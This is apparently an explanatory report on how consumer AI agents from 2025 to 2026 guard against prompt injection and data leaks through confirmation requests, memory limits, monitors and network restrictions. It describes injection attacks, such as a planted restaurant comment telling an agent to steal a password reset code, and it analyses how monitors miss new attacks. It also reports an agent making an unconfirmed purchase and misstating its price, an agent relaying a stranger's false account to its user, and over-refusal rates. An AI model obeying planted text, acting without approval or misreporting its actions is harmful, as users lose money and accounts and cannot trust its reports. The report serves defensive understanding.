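# Confirmation requests, memory defaults and data-leak controls in the consumer AI agents of 2025

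## What consumer agents do and how private data can leave them

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity released agents that consumers could use for shopping, bookings, email and online forms. These agents can make purchases or send messages, often from the user's own accounts, so their errors have consequences that a bad chatbot answer does not. They can also end up acting on behalf of someone other than the user.

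The makers responded with a fairly small set of measures. They had agents stop for approval before important actions, and they turned off the product's memory of its user or made it optional. They also restricted agents' network traffic and their access to websites and accounts.

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, shows the basic mechanism. The model received a screenshot of a browser window, chose a click or a keystroke, and repeated this with each new screenshot until it had finished or needed help. Later agents added connectors, which let them read or act in another service, such as email or cloud storage, without clicking through its web pages. OpenAI later renamed its connectors "apps".

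### A dinner booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a restaurant for a group dinner on an evening when she is free. The agent has to check her calendar, search her recent emails for who is coming and what they eat, compare restaurants on the web and fill in a booking form.

| Step | Private data the agent reads | Text by strangers the agent reads | What the agent sends out |
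|---|---|---|---|
| Check the calendar | Appointments, names of contacts | Invitations from other people | A query to the calendar service |
| Search recent emails | The contents of the mailbox | Any message from anyone who knows the address | A query to the mail service |
| Compare restaurants | Nothing new, but it still holds what it read before | Restaurant pages, reviews, comments | Search terms and the address of every page it opens |
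| Book a table | Name and phone number | The booking page | Those details, and a commitment to turn up |

Strangers' text enters at the first step, before the agent reaches the open web. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and social media posts among the places where an agent may encounter it. Data also starts to leave before the booking, because a browser must send a web page's address to a server to open the page, and that address can carry other text. A confirmation request (a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific action) would normally come just before the booking. It covers the most visible way for data to leave, but may not cover the page requests.

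OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* illustrates the risk with nearly the same dinner example. While looking for a restaurant with a table for six, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's mailbox and send it to a hostile website. The user may lose an account as a result.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product, sorts the dangers by who or what is at fault: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be hostile. Each calls for somewhat different safeguards.

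To guard against users who intend harm, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, blocked certain websites, and planned automated and human review for abuse after release. Confirmation requests do little to stop these users, since a person who wants to buy something illegal will approve the purchase.

Confirmation requests matter much more when the model errs, for instance by ordering the wrong product or addressing an email to the wrong person, because the user can catch the error before it takes effect. OpenAI added watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email when the user stops watching. It also had Operator decline some tasks, such as banking transactions, because it judged that a mistake there would do too much harm.

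To protect against hostile websites, OpenAI trained the model to resist planted instructions and added a monitor, a separate model that pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious. A model that labels content or actions in this way is called a classifier. Confirmations and watch mode also stayed on, and OpenAI called them "speed bumps for potential attackers". Half a year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) listed two further measures against hostile content: disabling memory and restricting the network requests the agent could make from its terminal, a tool for running code.

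Attacks by hostile websites overlap with model mistakes, since they succeed only if the model complies, and OpenAI itself classified them as a type of model mistake. The distinction still matters because attackers look for the model's weakest point, whereas ordinary mistakes are largely untargeted. A low error rate on everyday tasks is therefore poor evidence of safety against attack.

### Prompt injection and the way out

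In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow someone other than its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the confusion of commands with data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to how language models take in text. The user's request, the maker's instructions and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (small units of text), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, agree that current models do not rigorously separate trusted instructions from outside content. They add that agents increase the risk by planning in loops, because each round of reading and replanning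 is another chance for planted text to take effect.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone, often the user, tries to make a model break its rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text.

A successful injection can lead to a wrong answer, an unwanted action, or data exfiltration, which is the transfer of a user's private data to someone who should not have it. Private data can also leak without an attacker. For example, an agent might type personal details that the user never meant to share into an online form, which OpenAI counts as a model mistake.

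Companies that build these systems do not expect to eliminate prompt injection soon. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness of all large language models, and OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people and said it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If some attacks will get through, the harm depends largely on what a deceived agent can access.

A leak requires what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the dinner example, the mailbox contains the reset code, the malicious comment directs the agent to look for it, and the request to the hostile website sends it out. Removing any one of these would prevent the leak.

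Meta turned the idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change the agent can make, such as a purchase, as well as communication. One of Meta's hypothetical cases, similar to the dinner booking, is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds private information. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant opens only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it composed itself.

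Consumer agents cannot easily give up either of the first two properties. A booking agent, for example, needs to see the user's calendar and read restaurant pages. Access can still be limited for some tasks, and OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to run the agent logged out of their accounts when a task did not require them. But Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not stop injected text from reaching the model, and that such text may still distort an answer.

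Meta concedes that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail, for example because a user approves a warning without reading it. When an agent has all three properties and the safeguard is a confirmation request, private data can still leave if the user approves, so the protection is only about as reliable as the user's attention at that moment.

### What memory adds

In these products, memory is information about the user that the product keeps across conversations or browsing sessions. It creates two risks.

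An agent's memory holds data worth stealing. A product that has built up notes on someone's health, family and finances can expose those notes during an unrelated task. OpenAI gave this reason for launching ChatGPT agent with memory disabled.

An attacker can also plant instructions in an agent's memory. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a malicious document and saves part of it as a "fact", which can then influence the agent in later, unrelated conversations. They recommend keeping each user's memory strictly separate, possibly also separating different contexts for the same user, and letting users see and change what the agent has stored.

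Persistence also complicates the rule of two, which counts properties within a session. An agent might read a stranger's text on Monday, save some of it, and open the user's mailbox on Friday. Friday's session then contains untrusted text from memory, though it appears to contain none. Switching memory off prevents this and removes the stored data as a target, but the agent can still fetch private data live. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT agent also kept cookies between sessions, so a user who had signed in to a website once could leave the agent with access to that account for later tasks.

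### Model judgement and software rules

Some of these safeguards work only if a model judges a situation correctly. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase, which relied on the model recognising that it was about to do so. An attack that misleads the model about its task might also mislead it about whether to ask. A separate classifier adds a second check, but it is also a model that an attacker can try to fool. OpenAI acknowledged that many of Operator's safeguards relied on machine learning, and that making such systems robust against attackers was still an open research problem.

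Ordinary software enforces other safeguards regardless of the model's output. If memory is off, text on a web page cannot make the agent reveal saved memories. At launch, OpenAI limited ChatGPT agent's terminal to requests that download images or certain datasets and related information. During takeover, when the user controls the agent's browser to type a password, the product captures no screenshots.

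The same control can use a fixed rule or a model's judgement. By default, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, asks the user before it visits a new website. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user can instead have ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe. The second setting interrupts the user less.

Fixed rules cannot distinguish a wanted booking from an unwanted one. Lockdown Mode disables agent mode and limits web browsing to cached content, so a user who turns it on has to make her own bookings. Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither approach is enough alone, because software rules lack the context that a versatile agent needs and a model's reasoning offers no firm guarantee. They favour combining the two. That seems right, but it leaves open which safeguard has to hold when the other fails, and the products differ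 considerably on this.

Makers often use two measures in their own tests. One is confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks for it. If 200 actions in a test need confirmation and the agent asks before 180 of them, its recall is 90%. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, since needless requests do not lower the score. Recall also does not measure whether anyone reads the requests.

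Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose and which safeguards they leave on, so figures from tests as different as OpenAI's for Operator and ChatGPT agent should not be ranked together. For Operator, OpenAI reported an early version of this measure, which it called "susceptibility", using scenarios that had at some point worked on older versions of its model. For ChatGPT agent, it tested the model without the surrounding safeguards and reported the share of attacks that the model resisted.

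Low attack success rates can also be misleading. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

### The products and their dates

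- 23 January 2025: OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own remote browser, as a research preview. It later moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator website.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which joined Operator's browser to research tools and connected accounts, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) records. The company has since withdrawn it in favour of ChatGPT Work, which arrived on 9 July 2026 and could use signed-in websites from 25 August 2026.
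- 21 October 2025: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent inside. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced its retirement on 9 July 2026 and set 9 August 2026 as the date on which it would stop working.
- Also in 2025: Perplexity released Comet, a browser that was already out when Atlas appeared, as Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) noted. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome brought assistants into an existing browser.
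- 4 June 2026: OpenAI opened Lockdown Mode to all logged-in ChatGPT users, on top of its existing protections against leaks through web addresses.

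## Operator: an agent trained to ask before acting

OpenAI first offered Operator only to Pro subscribers in the United States, because it wanted to observe real use before expanding access. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) puts user control first among the product's safeguards, meaning that the agent should ask for input at critical points. Asking before every click would make the agent more trouble than doing the job by hand, but if it never asked, it would eventually buy the wrong thing. OpenAI wrote a policy defining when Operator should ask, and trained the model to follow it.

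### How OpenAI sorted tasks and actions

The policy separates tasks, the user's goals, from actions, the steps the agent takes towards them. In OpenAI's example, the task is to buy a pair of shoes, and the actions include searching online, going to a shop's checkout page and completing the order. OpenAI judged tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Searching for shoes does no harm, so Operator could simply do it. Ordering the wrong pair costs the user money and causes some annoyance, so the policy called for a safeguard before the order went through.

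Because the policy covers individual actions, a long task can involve few interruptions. Shopping, for example, may take dozens of clicks, but only the last one commits the user to anything. Operator declined a few tasks altogether, such as buying and selling stocks.

The policy and the product built around it gave Operator four ways to respond:

| Response | When it applied | Examples |
|---|---|---|
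| Proceed | Little harm, or easy to undo | Searching for shoes, opening a shop's checkout page |
| Ask | The action changes something outside the conversation | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Require watching | The website is one where a mistake could cost more | Email and financial services |
| Refuse | Too much harm if the agent gets it wrong | Banking transactions, stock trades, deciding on a job application |

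These safeguards could apply together. Operator asked before sending an email and required the user to watch while it worked in the mailbox. It refused banking transactions but required only supervision on financial websites, so a user could presumably have it look up information there.

OpenAI's two criteria can conflict. For example, a typo in an email is trivial, but the sender can't undo it. A wrong date in a calendar takes seconds to correct, but only if someone notices it in time. OpenAI did not publish a scale for weighing the two criteria against each other, and it named only some of the actions that required approval.

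### Deleting emails, step by step

One of OpenAI's published examples has a user ask Operator to delete all the emails under a Gmail label for notifications from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. With the rest of the product's design filled in, the task runs roughly as follows:

1. Operator opens Gmail in its remote browser. If the user has not signed in, it asks her to take over and type her password herself.
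2. Gmail handles sensitive information, so watch mode applies. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, Operator pauses and shows a warning. She can keep the task paused or return to monitoring it.
3. Operator finds the label and selects the emails. Selecting them changes nothing, so it does not ask.
4. Operator tells the user that it has selected the emails and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed.
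5. The user checks the selection, then approves it or stops the task.

The user had explicitly told Operator to delete the emails, but it still asked her to confirm. The request was useful because it came after Operator had selected the emails. She presumably still wanted the deletion, but she could now check whether Operator had selected the right ones. OpenAI's screenshot shows two selected emails, which are easy to check. With two thousand, she would have to trust that the rest of the selection resembled the part she could see.

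OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over when a task involved logins, payment details or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from software). Unlike a confirmation request, takeover keeps what the user types hidden from the agent. This protection lasts only while the user is typing. Once she hands back control, Operator works inside the account she has logged in to, with access to whatever it contains.

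Watch mode can detect whether the user is active and has the page open, but not whether she is paying attention. OpenAI also advertised that users could run several tasks at once in separate conversations, but watch mode limited this because a task on an email site would pause when the user left to check on another.

If the user had instead asked for a bank transfer, Operator should have declined even if she approved it. OpenAI also blocked some websites outright. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) lists many gambling sites, adult entertainment, and drug and gun retailers.

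### How often the model erred and how often it asked

To find out how many mistakes there were to prevent, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected uses such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe:

- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
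- In two cases it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

These rates are rough because they come from only 100 prompts, and the prompts were not a random sample of real use. OpenAI had to guess what people would do with the product before anyone had used it. Even with a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 21% for all errors and from about 2% to 11% for the five worse ones.

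The wrong date on the medication reminder is easy to correct once noticed, but a user who trusts the reminder may learn of the error only after missing a dose. A confirmation request would help if it displayed the date and the user compared it with the prescription. For the misdirected email, the request would have to show the recipient's address.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%. It tested how reliably the model asked for confirmation on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. Average confirmation recall was 92%, so the model failed to ask in about one case in twelve. OpenAI did not give recall for each category in January, so the average may hide categories where the model did worse. It also did not report how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

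The 90% estimate looks optimistic given the 92% recall. If the model asks before 92% of risky actions and users catch every mistake they are shown, the risk falls by 92%. If users catch only half of those mistakes, it falls by 46%. The 90% estimate therefore seems to depend on users almost never approving an error, and the recall figure does not measure how carefully they read the requests. OpenAI did not show its calculation, and it may have weighted severe errors more heavily.

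OpenAI reported a refusal recall of 94% on tasks that Operator should decline, such as banking transactions. It describes the test cases as synthetic, so they may be tidier than what real users type. A 6% miss rate is fairly high for tasks that OpenAI had judged too risky for the agent to attempt, though users could still stop some of them if Operator asks for confirmation before the final step.

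Within weeks, The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) described how Operator made a purchase without asking the columnist Geoffrey Fowler to confirm it. Fowler had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He signed in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. After he walked away from the computer, Operator bought eggs for $13.19 on Instacart and added a tip and a priority fee, which with other charges brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator reported it only afterwards, and gave the price as $19.68.

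Operator's other safeguards did not cover this case. Takeover kept Fowler's passwords private but left Operator logged in to an account with a stored card. Operator apparently did not require users to watch it on a grocery site, since it kept working after he left. Even if it had asked for confirmation, it might have asked him to approve the misreported price of $19.68, because a confirmation request is only as accurate as the model's reading of the page. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator misread a $13 discount on an internet plan as a price of $13 a month.

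OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI was still examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun tightening requirements for transactions and improving detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default.

### Planted instructions and the monitor

OpenAI tested Operator's susceptibility to prompt injection on 31 scenarios. With no safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions alone lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed those by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning. The separate injection monitor caught that one, and watch mode also covered it.

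The figures apply to this set of scenarios, not to the web at large. The set is harder than a random sample of hostile pages because OpenAI picked cases that had worked on older versions. But OpenAI also knew these cases while it was improving the model, so they are easier than new attacks would be. The same model did much better in another test, where OpenAI reported that it recognised all but one of the injections from an early internal testing session.

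OpenAI also brought in outside testers from 20 countries to attack the product. It advised them not to cause real harm, so in some cases they worked with mock websites, databases and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might therefore not include the worst that could happen in actual use.

In one published example, Operator read an email directing it to a survey and asked the user for permission before going there. This counts as a success because the user could say no. But Operator told the user that the email was from her and that she had asked it to complete the survey. If a stranger had sent the email, Operator would have repeated the stranger's version of events to the user, the only person who could stop it from going to the survey.

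The monitor was a separate classifier, so it did not rely on Operator's own understanding in this way. When it paused a task, the user had to decide whether to resume. OpenAI tuned it to miss as few injections as possible. It caught all but one of 77 injection attempts collected from testing sessions. The one it missed was a borderline case that did not work on Operator.

OpenAI could also update the monitor quickly, which is an advantage over retraining the main model. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This suggests that the 99% figure applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about, and that recall on a new kind of attack might be closer to 79% until someone noticed it.

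*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025), an outside academic study, tested Operator on 864 attack cases. The attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases when a warning or confirmation request during the attack counted as a block, and in 30.9% when a simulated user approved everything.

### Why most alarms would be false

The monitor's precision on OpenAI's test set was 90%, so nine out of ten alarms were real attacks. Operator users should have expected much lower precision, because attacks are much rarer in ordinary browsing than they were in the test set.

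OpenAI also ran the monitor on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it flagged 46 of them. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.34%, or one in 300 screens. The share of alarms that would be real also depends on how often a screen carries an attack. OpenAI did not publish that figure, so the following calculation assumes one in 10,000.

Out of a million screens, 100 would then carry an attack, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. The remaining 999,900 screens would be harmless, and the monitor would flag about 3,360 of those. The share of real alarms is

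99 / (99 + 3,360) ≈ 2.9%.

About 3% of the alarms would be real, so a user would see about 34 false alarms for each attack caught. That share depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. It would be about 23% if one screen in 1,000 carried an attack, and about 0.3% if one in 100,000 did.

The monitor can still be useful even if few of its alarms are real, because someone might lose an email account to a missed attack, while a false alarm takes only a moment and a click. If a task took 30 screens and false alarms were spread evenly, about one task in ten would include one. They probably cluster on certain pages, so some users would see many more than others. Still, nearly every alarm a user saw would be harmless, which would prepare them poorly for a real one.

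Operator raised a false alarm of this kind within days of its launch. Willison (2025) reported a screenshot from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in which Operator had paused over an innocuous sentence about assisting with user requests. It gave him the option to mark the screen as safe and resume. A user facing a real attack would have much the same choice, and would need some way to tell the attack from a false alarm.

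### The o3 update and later versions of the policy

In March 2025, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the model behind Operator for use in their own software. It kept the check for injections and a check for sensitive websites, but warned that the model was more likely to make mistakes outside a browser and that a successful injection could do more damage on a user's own computer. Developers could also change the model's instructions, which made it easier to get around the rules it had learned. OpenAI recommended human oversight in these settings.

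The consumer product received a new model on 23 May 2025. Until then Operator had run on a version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI replaced it with a version of o3, a model built for longer reasoning. It trained the new model on further examples of when to ask and when to refuse. In an addendum to its system card for o3, OpenAI (2025) reported results on the same tests:

| Test | GPT-4o version, January | o3 version, May |
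|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, all categories | 92% | 94% |
| Confirmation recall, financial transactions | No separate figure | 100% |
| Susceptibility to injection, 31 scenarios | 23% | 20% |
| Acceptable tasks wrongly refused | 30% | 13% |
| Injection monitor | 99% recall on 77 attempts | Unchanged |

The result for financial transactions is the most useful of these, given the earlier egg purchase. OpenAI did not say how many of the test tasks were payments, so the perfect score might rest on a few dozen cases or fewer, but it suggests that the company worked first on the missed confirmations that could cost users the most money. The overall gain is small. Two percentage points on 607 tasks is about 12 tasks, and when OpenAI reran the test in July, the two versions scored 90.8% and 92.1%. The drop in susceptibility is about one scenario out of 31, too little to show that the new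 model resisted injections better.

The newer model refused far fewer acceptable tasks than the first version, which OpenAI had deliberately made overcautious, and it did at least as well on harmful ones. The drop in wrongful refusals matters because users get little benefit from the protection if the agent keeps refusing their harmless requests.

OpenAI also checked whether the agent might reveal private information by mistake. It reviewed nine scenarios by hand, found low remaining risk, and credited confirmation requests with preventing most such leaks. Nine scenarios are enough to reveal an obvious flaw but too few to estimate how often leaks occur. OpenAI called the monitor the primary layer of defence against prompt injections, even though the monitor had not changed since January. The developer version stayed on GPT-4o, so products built on that version did not get these improvements.

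OpenAI continued to sort actions by how much user involvement they require after Operator ended. Its developer guide for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, *Computer use*, describes a fuller version of the policy with three levels. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's safety warning. The agent must ask every time before actions such as deleting data, sending messages, confirming payments or changing who can access a file. For other actions, including uploading files and logging in to a site the user asked it to visit, approval in the original request can be enough.

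Some of these rules have changed since January 2025. Operator was supposed to hand logins and CAPTCHAs to the user. Under the guide, an agent can log in if the user allowed it at the start, and it can solve a CAPTCHA after asking. The guide has no category of tasks that an agent should refuse, although OpenAI's general usage rules still apply. The guide is advice to other companies, so it does not show that OpenAI changed its own consumer products in the same way.

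The guide is stricter about private data. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, because a website can collect text before anyone submits the form. So the agent should ask before it types, unless the user has already approved that specific use. The same rule covers opening a web address that contains private information. When it asks, the agent should state which data it will share, with whom and why.

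OpenAI also advises developers to have an agent do as much safe work as it can and ask for confirmation immediately before the risky step, as Operator did with the selected emails. The agent may combine several imminent, well-defined actions in one request, but should not ask for approval of vague future steps.

Developers, as well as OpenAI, can now determine how often an agent asks for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, developers can write their own confirmation policies to suit the risk they are willing to accept. One agent may therefore ask for approval before a purchase that another agent, running on the same model, would make without asking.

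## ChatGPT agent: memory off, connectors on, and what replaced it

Operator had only a browser, so a hostile page could only steer it to other websites. ChatGPT agent, which succeeded Operator in July 2025, kept the visual browser and added a browser that read pages as plain text, a terminal for running code, and connectors to accounts such as Gmail and Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file from a website, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

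Operator could not write a long report, and deep research, OpenAI's tool for multi-step research, could not sign in to websites. ChatGPT agent combined them and could do both, but this gave one model access to the user's accounts while it read strangers' web pages. For example, OpenAI suggested asking the agent for a briefing on upcoming client meetings, based on the user's calendar and recent news. The agent would read her appointments through a connector and then open news sites. If an attacker had planted instructions on one of those sites and she had also left her email connector on, the attacker could try to make the agent search her mailbox.

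Operator would have had to open the mailbox in its browser to read a user's email, and watch mode required the user to be present there. OpenAI kept watch mode for ChatGPT agent but described it as applying to the visual browser. A connector returns the text of an email without opening a page, so ChatGPT agent could apparently read the same mailbox without the user present.

OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage in ChatGPT agent than in its earlier products because the agent could use more tools at once. It judged the product's overall risk higher even with the added safeguards, partly because more people would use it. OpenAI offered the agent to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, with the European Economic Area and Switzerland to follow.

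### Limits on memory, the terminal and connectors

OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use injected instructions to extract data from it. For example, if the agent read a shop's page while comparing running shoes, instructions hidden in the page could not make it reveal notes from an earlier conversation about an illness. Doing without memory is a small inconvenience in such a task, since the user may only have to repeat her shoe size.

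Theft was the only reason OpenAI gave, although the same step should also have blocked planted memories.

ChatGPT agent still kept conversations, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. Users could delete the agent's browsing data and sign it out of every website with a single control in the settings.

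OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the decision on memory, but it is unclear whether it did so before withdrawing the agent. OpenAI's release notes for the agent end on 8 August 2025 with its arrival on Enterprise and Edu plans. Neither they nor the general ChatGPT release notes from March to October 2026 announce a return of memory. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists memory as disabled at launch but also lists access to chat history and stored memories, though the second entry may describe ChatGPT in general.

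The terminal needed a different limit because code can send data as easily as fetch it. OpenAI allowed only GET requests, which browsers use to ask a server for a page or file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. This ruled out ordinary uploads and left a deceived agent with far fewer ways to send data from the terminal. GET requests can still carry data in the web address, and OpenAI later added a separate check on addresses to tackle this problem.

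At launch, connectors were read-only. The agent could summarise an inbox through the Gmail connector, but to send a reply it had to ask the user to sign in to Gmail in its browser. Actions with consequences therefore stayed in the browser, where confirmation requests and watch mode applied. The limit did less to prevent data theft, because an attacker only needed the agent to read a mailbox and send the text out by another route.

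Users chose which connectors the agent could use. OpenAI advised them to enable only those the current task needed, and to avoid vague requests such as asking it to check their email and "handle everything". For the group dinner described earlier, the user would turn on her calendar and email and leave cloud storage off. If the agent then followed instructions in a malicious restaurant comment, it could not open her tax returns, but it could still read the password reset code in her mailbox. Limiting connectors helps most with narrow tasks, and only if the user remembers to do it.

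### How the agent compared with Operator

OpenAI compared the agent with both versions of Operator on five tests. Higher is better in each:

| Test | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before actions that need confirmation | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignores irrelevant planted instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists exfiltration of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
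| Resists exfiltration of data it would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The agent ignored planted instructions more reliably than either version of Operator, but it was no better than the o3 version at protecting data. Attacks against the model succeeded in 22% of cases when they targeted data already in the conversation, such as an email the agent had read for the task, and in 33% when the agent had to retrieve the data, for instance by searching a mailbox.

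OpenAI did not explain why the second kind of attack worked more often, even though it requires extra steps, which should give the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. The tests drew on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses, and the scenarios for fetched data may have been harder to resist. OpenAI also did not publish the number of scenarios. If each test had 100, chance alone could easily produce the two-point and eight-point gaps between the agent and o3 Operator.

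The agent scored much higher, at 99.5%, on a test of its text browser that mixed irrelevant instructions with exfiltration attempts. OpenAI used synthetic examples for this test. The different browser may explain part of the gap, but attacks that people have developed against a product are probably also harder to resist than synthetic ones.

OpenAI measured all of these resistance figures on the model alone, without the monitors, filters, confirmation requests, watch mode and network limits around it, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often real attacks would have succeeded. If monitors had caught 80% of attacks and failed independently of the model, the share would have fallen from 33% to about 7%. But the monitors may miss the same harmless-looking pages that the model misses. OpenAI did not report a figure for the complete system.

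The fall in refusals is harder to explain by chance. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for o3 Operator. It refused 97% of tasks involving prohibited financial activities, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that invade someone's privacy.

If the agent failed to refuse a banned transfer, it would often still ask the user to confirm it, since in a separate test it asked before every financial transaction. But a user who has asked for a transfer will probably approve it, so the confirmation request does not enforce the ban.

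OpenAI also tested by hand whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight tasks. An agent that made this mistake in a quarter of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in ten, so the result rules out only a very high error rate.

### Missed requests in a long task

OpenAI called the agent's 91% confirmation recall an underestimate. It found that a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, in which the agent had not actually failed. OpenAI did not publish a corrected figure.

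Even a fairly high recall leaves room for misses when a task contains many actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to work through a backlog of messages and bookings, and 20 of its actions need approval. If recall is 91% and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least one missed request is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%.

The agent would miss 1.8 requests on average. If half of the recorded failures were errors in the test, true recall would be 95.5%, and the chance of at least one miss would still be about 60%.

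The assumption that misses are independent is probably the weakest one here. An agent that does not recognise that a kind of action needs approval is likely to miss it repeatedly within the same task. Misses would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, with several in each, and a user who had received sensible requests in ten earlier tasks might have little warning of them.

OpenAI reported much higher recall for actions it considered critical: 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 actions falls to about 2%.

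OpenAI did not say why critical actions fared better, but they are probably easier to recognise. A purchase usually ends at a checkout page with a total and a button, and sharing a document has its own menu. It is less clear whether moving a calendar entry needs approval, and the model's choice may differ from that of the test's designers. Training may also have helped. OpenAI tightened its requirements for transactions after Operator bought eggs without asking, and o3 Operator had already reached 100% on them.

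The critical categories would have excluded three of the five worst errors in OpenAI's first trial of Operator: the two bulk removals of email labels and the medication reminder with the wrong date. The 91% figure is more relevant to actions like these.

### From ChatGPT agent to the cloud browser

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours, even while the user is away. ChatGPT agent disappeared around the same time. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that OpenAI had not made clear how long the old agent would remain available. Another found that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue when the site asked for a login.

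OpenAI at first deliberately limited Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, to public pages. According to OpenAI, the July version did not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if a site required any of these. The agent could still take information from connected apps and enter it on a public page, for example to track a parcel mentioned in an email. But a hostile page could not use the browser to get into the user's bank account, because the browser could not sign in.

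OpenAI kept this version for less than seven weeks. From 25 August, Plus and Pro users could have the agent work on websites that required an account. OpenAI's examples included booking an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and checking the cost of X-rays through an insurer's website.

Less information reaches the model during the new sign-in step than during the rest of the task. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses while a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. ChatGPT then shows the user a separate form, and the user can inspect the address and the live page. The username and password then go straight to the remote browser without passing through the model, and OpenAI does not store them.

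In ChatGPT agent, takeover already kept passwords out of the model's view. The phishing check protects against a different risk, that the agent leads the user to a fake login page and she types her real password there.

Cookies keep the agent signed in for future tasks until the session expires or the user clears the data. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that two logins completed on an iPhone also worked from a Mac, because both devices used the same remote browser. Some of Voorhees's other attempts failed when login panels did not appear or the controls froze as he tried to take over. Notebookcheck pointed out that the signed-in session is now hidden from the user, who has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings to sign the agent out.

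### Permission to visit and permission to act

OpenAI gives users three settings for the websites that the cloud browser may open:

- "Always ask", the default, requires the user's approval for each new website.
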